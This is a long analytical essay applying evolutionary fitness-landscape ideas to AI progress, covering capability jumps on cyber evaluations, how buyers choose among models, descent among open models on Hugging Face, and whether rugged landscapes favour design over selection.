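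Zero Energy changed faster than this. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had a 6% chance and GPT-6 Astra a 92% chance, the difference would amount to five doublings, or 18 months of progress. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Cyber skills in general do not seem to improve fast enough to explain the difference. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, though newer models have since beaten that trend. By the same formula, the rise from 27% to 59% on Irregular's attack scenarios is only about 1.3 doublings, close to five months of progress at METR's rate.

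One possible explanation is that Zero Energy contains an obstacle that GPT-5.6 Sol could almost never get past and the Astra models almost always could. The chance of failure would then not be spread evenly over the task, and success could change much faster than the formula allows. AISI noticed that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. This behaviour may have got them past the obstacle. But as with the plates of *Stegosaurus*, we cannot tell from a new kind of behaviour how large a change in the model produced it.

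ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the length of task a particular model can do.

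Like a sudden jump, a smooth trend in capability is weak evidence about the shape of the landscape. The models METR tested come from different companies and differ in many ways. The average over all tasks could rise steadily even if each new model made a large, sudden improvement on a few tasks, as long as those tasks were different each time.

### How large the change was

Continuity is about variants that differ slightly, but most reports of sudden gains compare models that differ a great deal. PaLM failed the test of word meanings at 62 billion weights and passed it at 540 billion, with about ten times as much training compute. Suppose a score rises by 40 points between two such models. Google could in principle have trained 99 models in between, each with 2.3% more compute than the one before, and the average gain per step would have been 0.4 points. Most of the rise might still have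 come in one step, but nobody can tell from the two models at the ends.

The same applies to Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra belong to different generations, and Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line. AISI's test compares what the two models can do and doesn't measure how similar they are inside. If OpenAI changed the size, data and training between them, we would expect a large difference in success even on a smooth landscape.

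Comparisons between versions of one model are more useful, but they need many attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while the earlier version finished it in three of ten. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. A better test would run several versions saved close together during training, hundreds of times each and with several seeds, and score both the steps and the final result. If most of the rise in success still came between two adjacent versions, the landscape would have a steep step there.

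One steep rise would not make a landscape rugged in Wright's sense, because a staircase that only goes up has a single top and no valleys. A population can get stuck on a stair, where all the nearby variants are equally good, but it can also drift along the stair by chance until it reaches the next rise. A landscape would have deep traps like those in the NK model only if changes made things worse before they made them better. Fine-tuning on instructions did make small models worse, but few of the other sudden gains show any sign of first making things worse.

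### When only finished work counts

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a jump in measured capability can come from the metric, and that researchers can often make it disappear by choosing one that gives partial credit. But the people who use a model may need the whole task done. An attacker who completes 22 of 32 steps has not reached the protected data, and a company may have little use for nearly correct code that does not run. If competitive success depends on finished work, a jump created by the metric still matters to selection, because those selecting models apply the same metric.

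All-or-nothing tasks do not automatically stop selection, however. In the 30-step example, suppose the number of copies people make of a model is proportional to the share of tasks it finishes. Going from 90% to 91% success per step raises that share from 4.2% to 5.9%, so people make 39% more copies of the better model. Going from 98% to 99% leads to 36% more copies. Selection depends on relative success, so a small improvement increases the number of copies by about the same proportion for a poor model as for a good one.

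The landscape becomes flat at the bottom when buyers ignore the difference between success rates of 4.2% and 5.9%. They may not notice it, since detecting it takes more than a thousand attempts, or they may refuse any model that finishes less than half of its tasks. To meet that requirement, a model needs about 97.7% success per step. Buyers would then refuse models with 90% and 97% alike, but a rise from 97.6% to 97.8% would be enough for them to accept a model. Metrics don't show whether buyers behave like this, so finding out would take evidence from markets.

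Developers can often still make progress below such a line, because they don't have to select models by the same measure as their customers. They can compare unfinished attempts by loss, steps completed or milestones reached, and keep the better variant even if no customer would use either yet. The landscape for the same models can therefore be fairly smooth inside a company but have a sharp step outside it.

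This works only if the graded measure rises with the chance of eventually finishing. Earlier researchers proposed such a measure for grokking, based on wave-like patterns that form inside the network as it learns to add. In Tian and colleagues' mirrored split, the patterns formed weakly, which would have counted as slight progress, but the network never learned the unseen sums. A developer who selected networks by those patterns could have kept improving the measure without getting closer to a network that could add.

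## Whether small differences in quality bring small differences in success

Developers can choose how to grade their own experiments, but not how customers compare the finished models. Even if capability changed smoothly with a model's weights, the model's success could change abruptly or hardly at all, depending on how customers choose between models.

### How the rule for choosing sets the steepness

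Testers often rank AI models with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such test, in which a panel of judges compares models' work in pairs on 220 office tasks. (Artificial Analysis is an independent company that tests AI models.) Under the Elo formula, a model that leads another by D points wins a comparison with probability

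1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

A 10-point lead therefore wins about 51% of comparisons, and a 100-point lead wins 64%.

The better model's share of buyers depends on how many of these comparisons each buyer makes. If every buyer makes one comparison and chooses the winner, a model with a 10-point lead gets 51% of buyers. If every buyer makes 1,000 comparisons and chooses the model that wins more of them, it gets about 82%, and with 10,000 comparisons it gets nearly all buyers.

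Economists often use a similar formula for the share of buyers who choose the better of two products:

s = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−βΔ</sup>)

Here Δ is the gap in quality and β measures how closely choices follow quality. The formula comes from work Daniel McFadden published in 1974. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains, each buyer picks the option they value most, but an observer can measure only part of that value. The unmeasured part varies from buyer to buyer, and the less it varies, the higher β is.

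| β | Share with a gap of 0.01 | Share with a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 50 | 62.2% | 99.3% |

A quality gap of 0.1 hardly affects the models' shares at β = 1 but almost entirely determines them at β = 50. In every row, though, a better model gets a larger share. As long as that holds, success peaks where quality peaks, so a steep choice rule cannot by itself create a valley.

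A gentle rule can also reach the same result as a steep one over enough rounds. At β = 1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the better model's odds by about 1.105 each round. Starting from equal numbers, the better model makes up 73% of the population after ten rounds and 99.3% after 50. The steep rule needs only one round, but in that round it also removes nearly all the other variants, including any that might have led to something better.

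Some buyers, such as those who need a whole task finished, refuse any model below a certain standard. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that every buyer has their own minimum quality and pays only for a model that reaches it. Total demand then rises gradually with quality only if these minimums differ. Suppose 1,000 buyers have minimum scores spread evenly between 50 and 90. Each extra point in that range brings in 25 more buyers. If all 1,000 have a minimum of 70 instead, raising a model's score from 69 to 70 increases the number of buyers from zero to 1,000.

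Buyers may come to differ less in what they choose. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that AI agents shopping for people make more uniform choices than people do, and that updating an agent's model can shift market shares substantially. This evidence is about consumer goods, but if agents also start choosing which AI models to use, small differences in quality between models could bring larger differences in success than they do now.

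### A valley between two kinds of buyer

When buyers want different things, success can have real valleys, where sales fall and later recover even though the model improves at every step. Suppose 50 buyers take the cheapest model that scores at least 40, and another 50 take the model with the highest score at any price. Rivals sell a model that scores 40 for $1 and one that scores 60 for $10. A developer whose model scores 40 and costs 90 cents wins the first 50 buyers. If each improvement raises both the score and the price a little, the model soon costs more than $1 and loses them all. It then sells to nobody until its score passes 60, when it wins the other 50 buyers.

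*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a milder version. In its model, a cheap open-source entrant attracts users who get little value from AI, while those who get a lot stay with the premium product. The premium company's best response is to lower its prices for the users in between, which would make the valley shallower.

Usage is spread across models of different quality, including those in the middle. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps send requests to hundreds of models, and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. They matched usage to Artificial Analysis' index of test results, on which the best model in December 2025 scored just over 0.7. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored 0.44, and the 90th percentile was about 0.6. Programmers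 used models that averaged 0.51, while people who wanted translations used models that averaged 0.32. A model can therefore sell well at many levels of quality below the top. There could still be valleys within a single use, where buyers' needs are more alike.

### How buyers respond to better and cheaper models

The clearest measurement by Demirer and colleagues concerns price. Several companies may host the same open-source model, so their customers get identical weights at different prices. They estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, which means that a host that cuts its price by 10% processes about 12% more tokens. If customers always took the cheapest offer, a tiny price cut would win the whole market. The measured response is gradual, but it describes competition between hosts rather than between models, and OpenRouter's software makes some of the choices automatically.

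Many buyers also don't respond to large price differences between models. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. The test scores may miss differences in quality that users notice, or users may distrust the cheaper models.

Individual firms concentrate their use on one model much more than the market as a whole does. In any given month, more than half of the firms on Azure used only one model. Most of the firms that used several still gave more than 90% of their work to one of them, and Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mainly trying out the others. So a firm's choice can be close to all or nothing, while total demand stays divided because different firms choose different models.

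Success also seems to rise more steeply with quality within a single use than across the whole market. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of all the market shares, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. Translation scored close to 8,000, so the leader must have had between about 80% and 89% of that market. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and the market as a whole scored much lower than the separate uses. But a dominant model may be much better than its rivals, so concentration alone does not measure how strongly buyers respond to a small difference in quality.

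Higher test scores do not always bring more users. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude was used more, although it cost more ($3 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini) and scored lower on a programming test (60.4% without extended reasoning, against 72.9% for Gemini). The comparison is not entirely fair, because at first OpenRouter offered only a free version of Gemini with a limit on requests. But Fradkin also found that popular apps used several models at once, which suggests that not everyone agreed on which was best.

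Buyers face similar trade-offs among the current leading models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scored 61 on the company's index, one point more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon. It also cost about 17% less per task and took 21 minutes instead of 36. As a coding agent, Neon scored 59, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 58. Neon cost $6.86 per task, compared with $15.47 for Fable and $12.61 for Opus. The scores are nearly tied, but the difference in cost is large for a buyer who runs thousands of tasks. Artificial Analysis gives no sales figures, so these comparisons don't show how buyers choose.

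The same new model can be a better deal for one use and a worse deal for another. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token. In coding it used a third as many tokens, so it cost about the same per task, and it scored two points higher. On the general index the two models scored the same, and Astra's token savings did not offset its higher price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. A more capable model at that price would make no difference to buyers with such tasks.

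These studies suggest that small differences in quality have fairly small effects on total demand, mainly because buyers disagree. But none of them measured how a small gain in quality affects demand with everything else held fixed. Luck and network effects, such as people using whatever their colleagues use, also make the effect of quality harder to measure.

### How traits pass down family trees of open models

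Commercial developers rarely explain how one model descends from another, but records exist for open models. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, stores a short description of each one, which can include the model it was derived from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the platform and used these descriptions to draw family trees.

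Some models have many more descendants than others. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146, spread over several generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned versions and the other 13 were quantized, or compressed by storing the weights less precisely. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

Laufer and colleagues treated the descriptions as the models' DNA and found that members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, so the recorded traits are partly heritable. These traits also changed quickly. About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, and 23% had a different task, such as classifying text instead of generating it.

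Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If each child kept 90% of its parent's traits and changed the rest at random, two siblings would both keep the original version of only about 81% of the traits, so they should differ more from each other than from the parent. If developers instead changed the same 10% in the same way every time, the siblings would be identical and both would differ from the parent. The real pattern lies somewhere between these cases, and Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes have a direction.

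Licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent model's terms. Models that support many languages have descendants that list only a few, usually including English. A child model's documentation is about half as long as its parent's. Licence changes are so consistent that Laufer and colleagues could put the 20 most common licences in an order that 84% of the changes followed. A similar ordering of tasks matched 95% of task changes.

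They suggest that models are adapting to pressures from the market and from developers' habits. But a steady difference between parents and children is not yet evidence of selection, because it belongs to the last term of the Price equation, not to the covariance that measures selection. If every developer who fine-tunes a model gives it a permissive licence, permissive licences will spread even if they don't affect how often people copy a model. To find selection, researchers would have to check whether models with permissive licences have more children than similar models without them.

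The descriptions also contain no weights and hardly any information about capability, so two models with identical entries could behave very differently. Some of the likeness between siblings may come from software, since the documentation for about 30% of descendants mentions automatic generation. The family trees are therefore good evidence of descent and directed change, but they provide little evidence about whether small changes to a model have small effects on its success.

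### Better descendants that few people download

In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four family trees on questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and compared the scores with downloads. Models in the same tree cost the same to run, so cost could not explain why people preferred one to another.

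In the tree of Llama 3.1 8B, the best popular model solved 83.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a rarely downloaded descendant solved 96.0%. In the tree of Mistral 7B, the gap was 40 points. Every tree contained an unpopular model that scored higher than the popular ones on all the tests combined. Yet the two official versions of Qwen2.5 3B received more than 80% of the downloads in their tree.

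Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, but not those of 13 or 40 points. The combined test had 2,500 questions, which gives each score a standard error of almost a percentage point, and the top score among several hundred models is usually partly luck. In one tree, the winner led by only 0.8 points. A descendant may also do well on a set of mathematics problems because its developer trained it on similar ones, in which case users lose little by ignoring it.

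If a gain of 13 points brings hardly any downloads, success among these descendants barely depends on what the model itself can do, so S is low in Godfrey-Smith's terms. The fitness landscape is then nearly flat, which is a different problem from ruggedness. Selection can't accumulate improvements that don't affect how often people copy a model, even if capability changes smoothly with the weights.

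Users may not know about the better models. More than 90% of the hidden gems had no documentation of the relevant strengths. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that popular ones had longer documentation, more code examples and more links to papers and software. They trained a classifier on 31 such features, none of which was a test score. Given one model from the top 10% by downloads and one from the bottom 80%, the classifier ranks the more popular one higher about 86% of the time.

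Longer documentation may not cause the downloads, since well-known companies probably both write more and attract more users. A model's file size was also a useful predictor, and larger models tend to be more capable. Wu and colleagues left out models with fewer than two likes, which removed more than nine in ten of those that had passed their earlier filters, so their results are weak evidence about the many models that almost nobody uses. Still, if longer documentation does increase downloads, the thinner documentation that Laufer and colleagues observed in descendants puts them at a disadvantage unrelated to their capability.

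Downloads are also an imperfect measure of success. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between rankings by downloads and by likes, and automated software accounts for some downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also tracks the number of derivatives. That number is closer to biological reproduction than downloads are, because a model that people use but never modify has no descendants.

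A better way of finding good models would make the fitness landscape steeper, even if the models themselves stayed the same. Kahana and colleagues designed a search that tests every candidate on a few questions, drops most candidates early and uses the remaining questions to test the best. With an average of 50 questions per model, it typically found one of the top three or four models in a tree of several hundred. If Hugging Face ran such a search and put the winners at the top of its listings, small differences in capability could start to affect which models people copy.

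### Models, product lines and descendants

A small improvement can bring a large change in success for one model but little change for its company's product line as a whole. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell sharply, by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of other companies' models hardly changed. Total use of Anthropic's models also changed little at first, since most of the new model's users came from the old one.

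Large companies seem to choose a supplier's product line rather than individual models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of enterprise teams had upgraded in the past year to a newer model from a supplier they already used, and only 11% had switched suppliers. Anthropic's share of spending still rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, partly because customers add a second supplier without dropping the first. On OpenRouter, where more of the customers are start-ups, the lead passed between Anthropic, Google and xAI within a year.

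Selection among product lines has few candidates to act on. Demirer and colleagues counted only ten makers of closed-source models, and one product line seldom produces another. Competition can reward some of these companies and ruin others, but step-by-step improvement must happen mostly inside each company, where engineers compare many versions before customers see any. Fine-tuned descendants of open models, by contrast, are numerous, and people freely copy and modify them, but most have few or no users.

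Developers choose open base models both to use and to build on, so a slightly better one could have many more descendants. *Fusing finetuned models for better pretraining* (2022) reports that people downloaded the base model T5-Small three million times in a month, a hundred times as often as its most popular fine-tuned version. It interprets this as a sign that few people found fine-tuned models useful as starting points. If so, many lines of descent end after one generation, which leaves little chance for improvements to build on each other.

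### When a rival moves the landscape

In early September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, which overtook all of Google's models on the Artificial Analysis index. Google's best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was then in tenth place, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). By the end of the month, a new model had put Google back among the top three companies, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

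Price changes can also move a model up or down relative to its rivals. Gemini 4 Argon had the same score as GPT-6 Astra and, with a launch discount, cost 60% as much per task. When the discount ended, it would cost about 1.2 times as much as Astra, without any change to its weights.

Under the choice rule, a new model can reduce the shares of older models but not change the ratio between them. Suppose two equally good models each have half the market, and a third arrives that is better by 0.1. Each older model ends up with 32% of buyers at β = 1 and less than 1% at β = 50. Their shares stay equal in both cases because of the rule's assumption that a newcomer takes buyers from each rival in proportion to that rival's share. If real markets worked like this, new releases would not affect selection between two older variants. A variant with 20% more users than the other before a release would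 still have 20% more afterwards.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users mainly from its own predecessor, so its release did not follow this pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, took few users from any of the popular models and seems to have attracted new demand. So a release may change the landscape a great deal for similar models but hardly at all for different ones. Darwin expected something like this in nature, where closely related forms compete most severely because they need the same things.

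Some users stay with an old model when a new one comes out. Claude 3.7, for example, kept a substantial following after the release of Claude 4. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* calls this surprising, because switching models on OpenRouter is easy. It suggests that testing a new model may be more of a burden than it appears, or that customers may have built their software around the old one. This makes the fitness landscape flatter, because a slightly better rival wins few of these users.

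But most models are not used for long. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 language models in more than 108,000 scientific papers. Use of a model typically rose after its release, peaked, and then declined as newer models appeared. At β = 1, a variant with a lead of 0.1 takes 50 rounds of selection to take over a population, and a new model may replace the population long before then.

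Whether the small advantage survives depends on what the newer models inherit. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, found that communities on Hugging Face tend to move from one release to the next as models become obsolete. They usually can't reuse their fine-tuned weights on a new base model, because changes to one model's weights rarely fit another's. But they can keep their training data and methods, so improvements to these can keep accumulating after the original model falls out of use.

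## Whether a rugged landscape favours design over selection

When fine-tuned weights no longer fit the latest base model, their makers still know how they improved the old one. Selection has no knowledge of this kind, and it is tempting to think that such knowledge matters most where the landscape is rugged. The argument goes like this:

1. Selection improves a population by small steps, and each step has to pay off at once.
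2. On a rugged landscape, small steps soon end on a peak that may be low.
3. Designers can jump to distant parts of the landscape.
4. So the more rugged the landscape is, the greater the advantage of design over selection.

The conclusion does not follow from the third premise, because being able to jump does not guarantee landing somewhere better. The second premise is also weaker than it looks.

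### Whether peaks trap selection

The first premise is nearly right. Most mutations are small, but Kauffman and Levin (1987) point out in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* that some are long jumps. For example, if a gene loses a single unit of DNA, the cell misreads everything after the gap, and almost all the later parts of the protein change.

The second premise is Wright's old worry, and recent work makes it less pressing. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which biologists built all 32 combinations of five mutations that together make a bacterium highly resistant to an antibiotic. The mutations can arise in 120 different orders. Epistasis stops selection from following most of them, but in 18 orders resistance rises at every step. A much larger study of the bacterial enzyme DHFR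 found many peaks, but uphill paths led from the same very large set of variants to all the high ones.

Even completely random landscapes have more uphill paths than biologists once thought. If each site in a long gene has four possible versions and every variant's fitness is a random number, uphill steps lead to the average peak from about 53% of all variants. Kauffman and Levin had concluded that uphill climbs from any one starting point could reach only a tiny fraction of the peaks. The results differ because Kauffman and Levin considered climbs of typical length, while the 53% figure includes every uphill path, however unlikely a population is to take it.

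A population usually takes one of the many short routes to a mediocre peak, even if a long route to a high peak exists. In some model landscapes that Srivastava and colleagues discuss, adding more possible versions of each gene increased the number of uphill paths to the highest peak but made a population less likely to reach it.

The number of peaks can even be misleading. NK landscapes with a small K have relatively few peaks for their size, yet uphill paths between distant variants almost disappear as the number of genes grows, because a few interacting genes can form a valley that no uphill path crosses, whatever the other genes do. But in Durrett and Limic's simulation with K = 1, a population that got stuck had already climbed most of the way. How much selection loses on a rugged landscape therefore depends on the height of the peaks where populations stop, which can't be found by counting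 peaks.

### What a blind jump is worth

Kauffman and Levin worked out what happens when a searcher jumps so far that the fitness of the starting point says nothing about the fitness of the landing point. Suppose we start from an average design, so half of all designs are better. A random jump improves on it with probability 1/2, which means waiting two trials on average. The better design we land on is typically halfway up the remaining ranking, so only a quarter of all designs beat it, and the next improvement takes four trials. The one after that takes eight. After G trials, the number of improvements is therefore about

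S = log<sub>2</sub> G

Each new improvement takes roughly as many trials as all the earlier ones combined, so 10 improvements take about a thousand trials and 20 take about a million.

A company with a large budget can start from a much better design by trying 1,000 random ones at once and keeping the best, but its waiting time still doubles after each improvement.

The rule held up well in two simulations. In one, Kauffman and Levin tried to evolve model networks of 50 or 100 genes towards a chosen pattern of activity, changing half of the connections at each jump. In the other, they looked for the shortest route through 100 cities. They also varied the size of the jump. Searches that made one change at a time improved quickly but stalled after about 60 steps. Those that made two or three changes at a time kept improving for longer. Four changes did worse than three, and long jumps did worse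 still. Kauffman and Levin suggest that jumping a long way from a good hill throws away the information that the hill is good. Large jumps are most useful early on, when the current design is poor.

So if designers jump blindly, a rugged landscape gives them only a modest advantage. Slightly larger steps than usual can carry a population across small valleys, but selection among variants with two or three mutations can do this too.

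Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, used a similar model to study companies. Each company was a combination of attributes that affected one another's value. Companies adapted by small changes, and less successful ones failed. When the attributes interacted strongly, a company's form at its founding had a lasting effect because it influenced which peak the company found. These tightly coupled companies often failed when the environment changed, and their survival was strongly associated with successful reorientation, meaning a drastic change of form. The association was not strong among loosely coupled companies because small adjustments worked well enough for them.

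This supports the idea that ruggedness makes large changes more valuable relative to small ones. But the companies in the simulation jumped at random, so the result favours large steps and gives little evidence about foresight. A company can also have intentions without being a good designer. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) argue that companies act deliberately but know only the few options close to their current position, so they too tend to climb the nearest peak.

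### Maps of the landscape

A jump is much more useful to someone who has a rough idea where to land. Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, simulated decision-makers whose mental map of a complicated landscape had fewer dimensions than the landscape itself. This crude map was still a powerful guide to where the search should begin, and it usefully narrowed the trial and error that followed.

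A map that leaves out most of a rugged landscape can still help, because it averages over the peaks and valleys within each region. Suppose a company faces ten yes-or-no choices, which give 1,024 possible strategies, and its managers consider only three of those choices. Their map has eight regions of 128 strategies each. If strategies typically score 10 points above or below their region's average, the average of all 128 varies by less than one point from chance alone. The managers can therefore see that one region is five points better than another, choose it, and then improve by trial and error within it. The same kind of averaging let an evolution strategy follow a slope in a language model's weight space despite the fine-scale roughness.

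The map helps only if the landscape has some large-scale pattern. Suppose a design's score is the number of its parts that are in their better state, plus a random bump that differs for every combination of parts and is typically about three points. If an engineer improves one part, the expected gain is one point, but the score rises only 59% of the time because the old and new designs have different bumps. If the engineer improves ten parts at once, the score rises 99% of the time. If the engineer changes ten parts and gets three wrong, the score still rises by four points on average, and it rises 83% of the time. Here the argument from ruggedness works, because the bumps often outweigh the gain from a small step but much less often outweigh the gain from a large step in the right direction. Without the large-scale pattern, a jump from an average design succeeds half the time however many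 parts the engineer changes, and knowledge of the parts is useless.

Studies of patents suggest that inventors do have such maps. Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, treat invention as a search through combinations of components. They argue that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, rules out fruitless ones, and encourages them to continue when early results are bad. In their patent analysis, science helped most when the components were tightly coupled, so that changing one affected how well the others worked.

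The third effect is the only one that selection cannot reproduce. In the two-gene valley, an inventor who tries A alone sees a loss of 10% and would normally give up, but a theory that predicts a gain from A and B together gives the inventor a reason to add B. Patents are imperfect evidence, though, since people rarely patent their failures, and inventors who use science may differ from other inventors in skill and funding.

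Maps also have drawbacks. Gavetti and Levinthal found that switching to a new map can help a company adapt, because it draws attention to parts of the problem that the old map left out. But a company that switches may lose the practical knowledge it built up under the old map. An AI company that adopts a new kind of network would probably face this problem, since its engineers would need to recheck many of the settings and tricks they had learned for the old one.

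### Scaling laws as a map

AI developers have an unusually useful map in scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict a model's loss from a few quantities such as its number of weights and amount of training data. Suppose the loss falls by 5% each time a developer doubles the training compute. The developer can check this on small runs that use 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute, then predict that a run using 1,024 units will have a loss about 30% lower than the 8-unit run. Such a prediction can justify spending a large sum on a model far bigger than any the company has trained.

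This is a designed leap guided by a low-dimensional map, much as in the simulations of Gavetti and Levinthal. But the map exists because loss changes smoothly along those dimensions. If doubling the compute sometimes halved the loss and sometimes raised it, four small runs would not help researchers predict the loss of a large one. So one of the best examples of foresight in AI depends on a smooth landscape, at least in the directions the formula covers.

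The map predicts only loss, and Wei and colleagues could not use falling loss to predict the size at which a model would start to succeed at a particular task. Researchers also cannot trust a formula fitted to one architecture to hold for a very different one until they have trained several models of the new kind.

### When ruggedness hurts designers too

Even the most original architecture depends on a long series of small steps. It starts with random weights and performs no better than guessing. Training then changes the weights perhaps hundreds of thousands of times by gradient descent, a local search. If weight space were so rugged that training stopped early on a poor peak, engineers could not benefit from a good architecture, or even discover that it was good.

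The word "rugged" is therefore ambiguous in this argument, because it could describe either the design space or the weight space. Engineers would gain the most if the design space were rugged and the weight space were smooth. They could then jump between architectures that no series of small improvements connects, and rely on training to make each one work. A rugged weight space would hinder them about as much as it hinders selection.

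Extreme ruggedness also makes prediction impossible. On an NK landscape with K = N − 1, testing a million variants gives an engineer no information about the fitness of the next one. The engineer can only try variants at random, and each improvement takes twice as long to find as the last. Design should therefore have the greatest advantage at intermediate ruggedness, where small steps get stuck on local peaks but engineers can still learn a pattern.

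Designers can also make the landscape smoother by making a system modular. Suppose a system has 20 parts that all interact, and each part has two versions. Finding the best of the about one million possible designs may require testing every one. If an engineer divides the parts into four blocks of five that do not affect one another, each block has only 32 versions, so 128 tests are enough. Selection through undirected trial and error then works well too.

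*Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) proves that improvements lead to a peak quickly when the interactions between parts are simple enough. Two parts are linked if changing one can turn an improvement in the other into a harm. If the links form a tree, with no closed loops, any sequence of improvements reaches a peak in at most n(n + 1)/2 steps for n parts with two versions each, or 210 steps for 20 parts. The peak need not be the highest one. When the network of links is only slightly more complicated than a tree, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of parts.

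Modularity can have a drawback. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* compares products made from modular components to gently sloping hills, and breakthroughs that rely on tightly coupled parts to craggy peaks. On this view, a company that keeps its parts independent gets steady improvement but may miss designs that work only because every part suits the others. Theories of business performance have mostly left out how searching a landscape and reshaping it affect each other, according to *Searching, Shaping, and the Quest for Superior Performance*. The argument from ruggedness leaves this out too, because it compares design and selection on a fixed landscape.

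### Long climbs without valleys

The argument also assumes that selection does well if nothing traps it. But in 2019 the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev showed that even on a landscape with a single peak and no valleys, uphill steps can take an impractically long time to reach the top.

A landscape with three genes shows how this can happen. Write each variant as three digits, and let fitness rise by one at each step of this sequence:

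000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

The only peak is 100, because every other variant has a fitter neighbour. A population at 000 can reach the peak in one step by changing the first gene. But if it always takes the smallest improvement available, it visits all eight variants in seven steps. The same construction with ten genes allows a climb of 1,023 steps, and each additional gene doubles the length.

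Always taking the largest improvement would reach the peak quickly in this example, but Kaznatcheev built other single-peaked landscapes on which that rule is slow. Srivastava and colleagues report that on one of them, with 120 genes, a population making one improvement every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak.

Choosing improvements at random is sometimes faster than always choosing the largest one. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) studies landscapes whose parts have an order, so that the best version of each part depends only on earlier parts. Someone who takes improvements at random soon gets the first part right, then the second, and so on. Always taking the largest improvement may mean repeatedly adjusting the later parts, where the gains are bigger, and redoing that work whenever an earlier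 part changes. On some of these landscapes, this second method takes exponentially many steps. AI developers who always keep the best-scoring variant could in principle have the same problem.

These results show that a landscape can be hard to search without being rugged, but they favour design only when the designer knows how the parts interact. Such a designer could go straight to the peak. Without that knowledge, jumping doesn't solve the problem, because no method that learns about the landscape only by testing variants can guarantee finding the peak of every single-peaked landscape in a reasonable time. When a landscape may have many peaks, probably no fast method, local or not, can always find even one.

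Failing to reach the peak may not matter much either. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) placed a simulated population on a hard single-peaked landscape. The population's fitness rose to between 95% and 100% of the maximum and stayed there, although its genes remained very different from those at the peak. Kaznatcheev and his co-authors also point out that a population on such a landscape might never settle down, which leaves room for open-ended evolution. Such a landscape could suit a company that wants continual improvement more than perfection.

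No one knows whether landscapes like these are common in nature. Measurements on AI systems have shown little sign of them so far. For example, when Pushak and Hoos tuned training settings one at a time, the results were statistically tied with the best, whatever order they used. But they tuned only a handful of settings, and the long climbs appear as the number of interacting parts grows.

### Design can win on a single smooth peak

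Design can have a substantial advantage over selection even on a smooth landscape, which suggests that ruggedness isn't the main reason for designers' advantage. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by the financial economist Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, gives an example in models whose landscape has only one peak.

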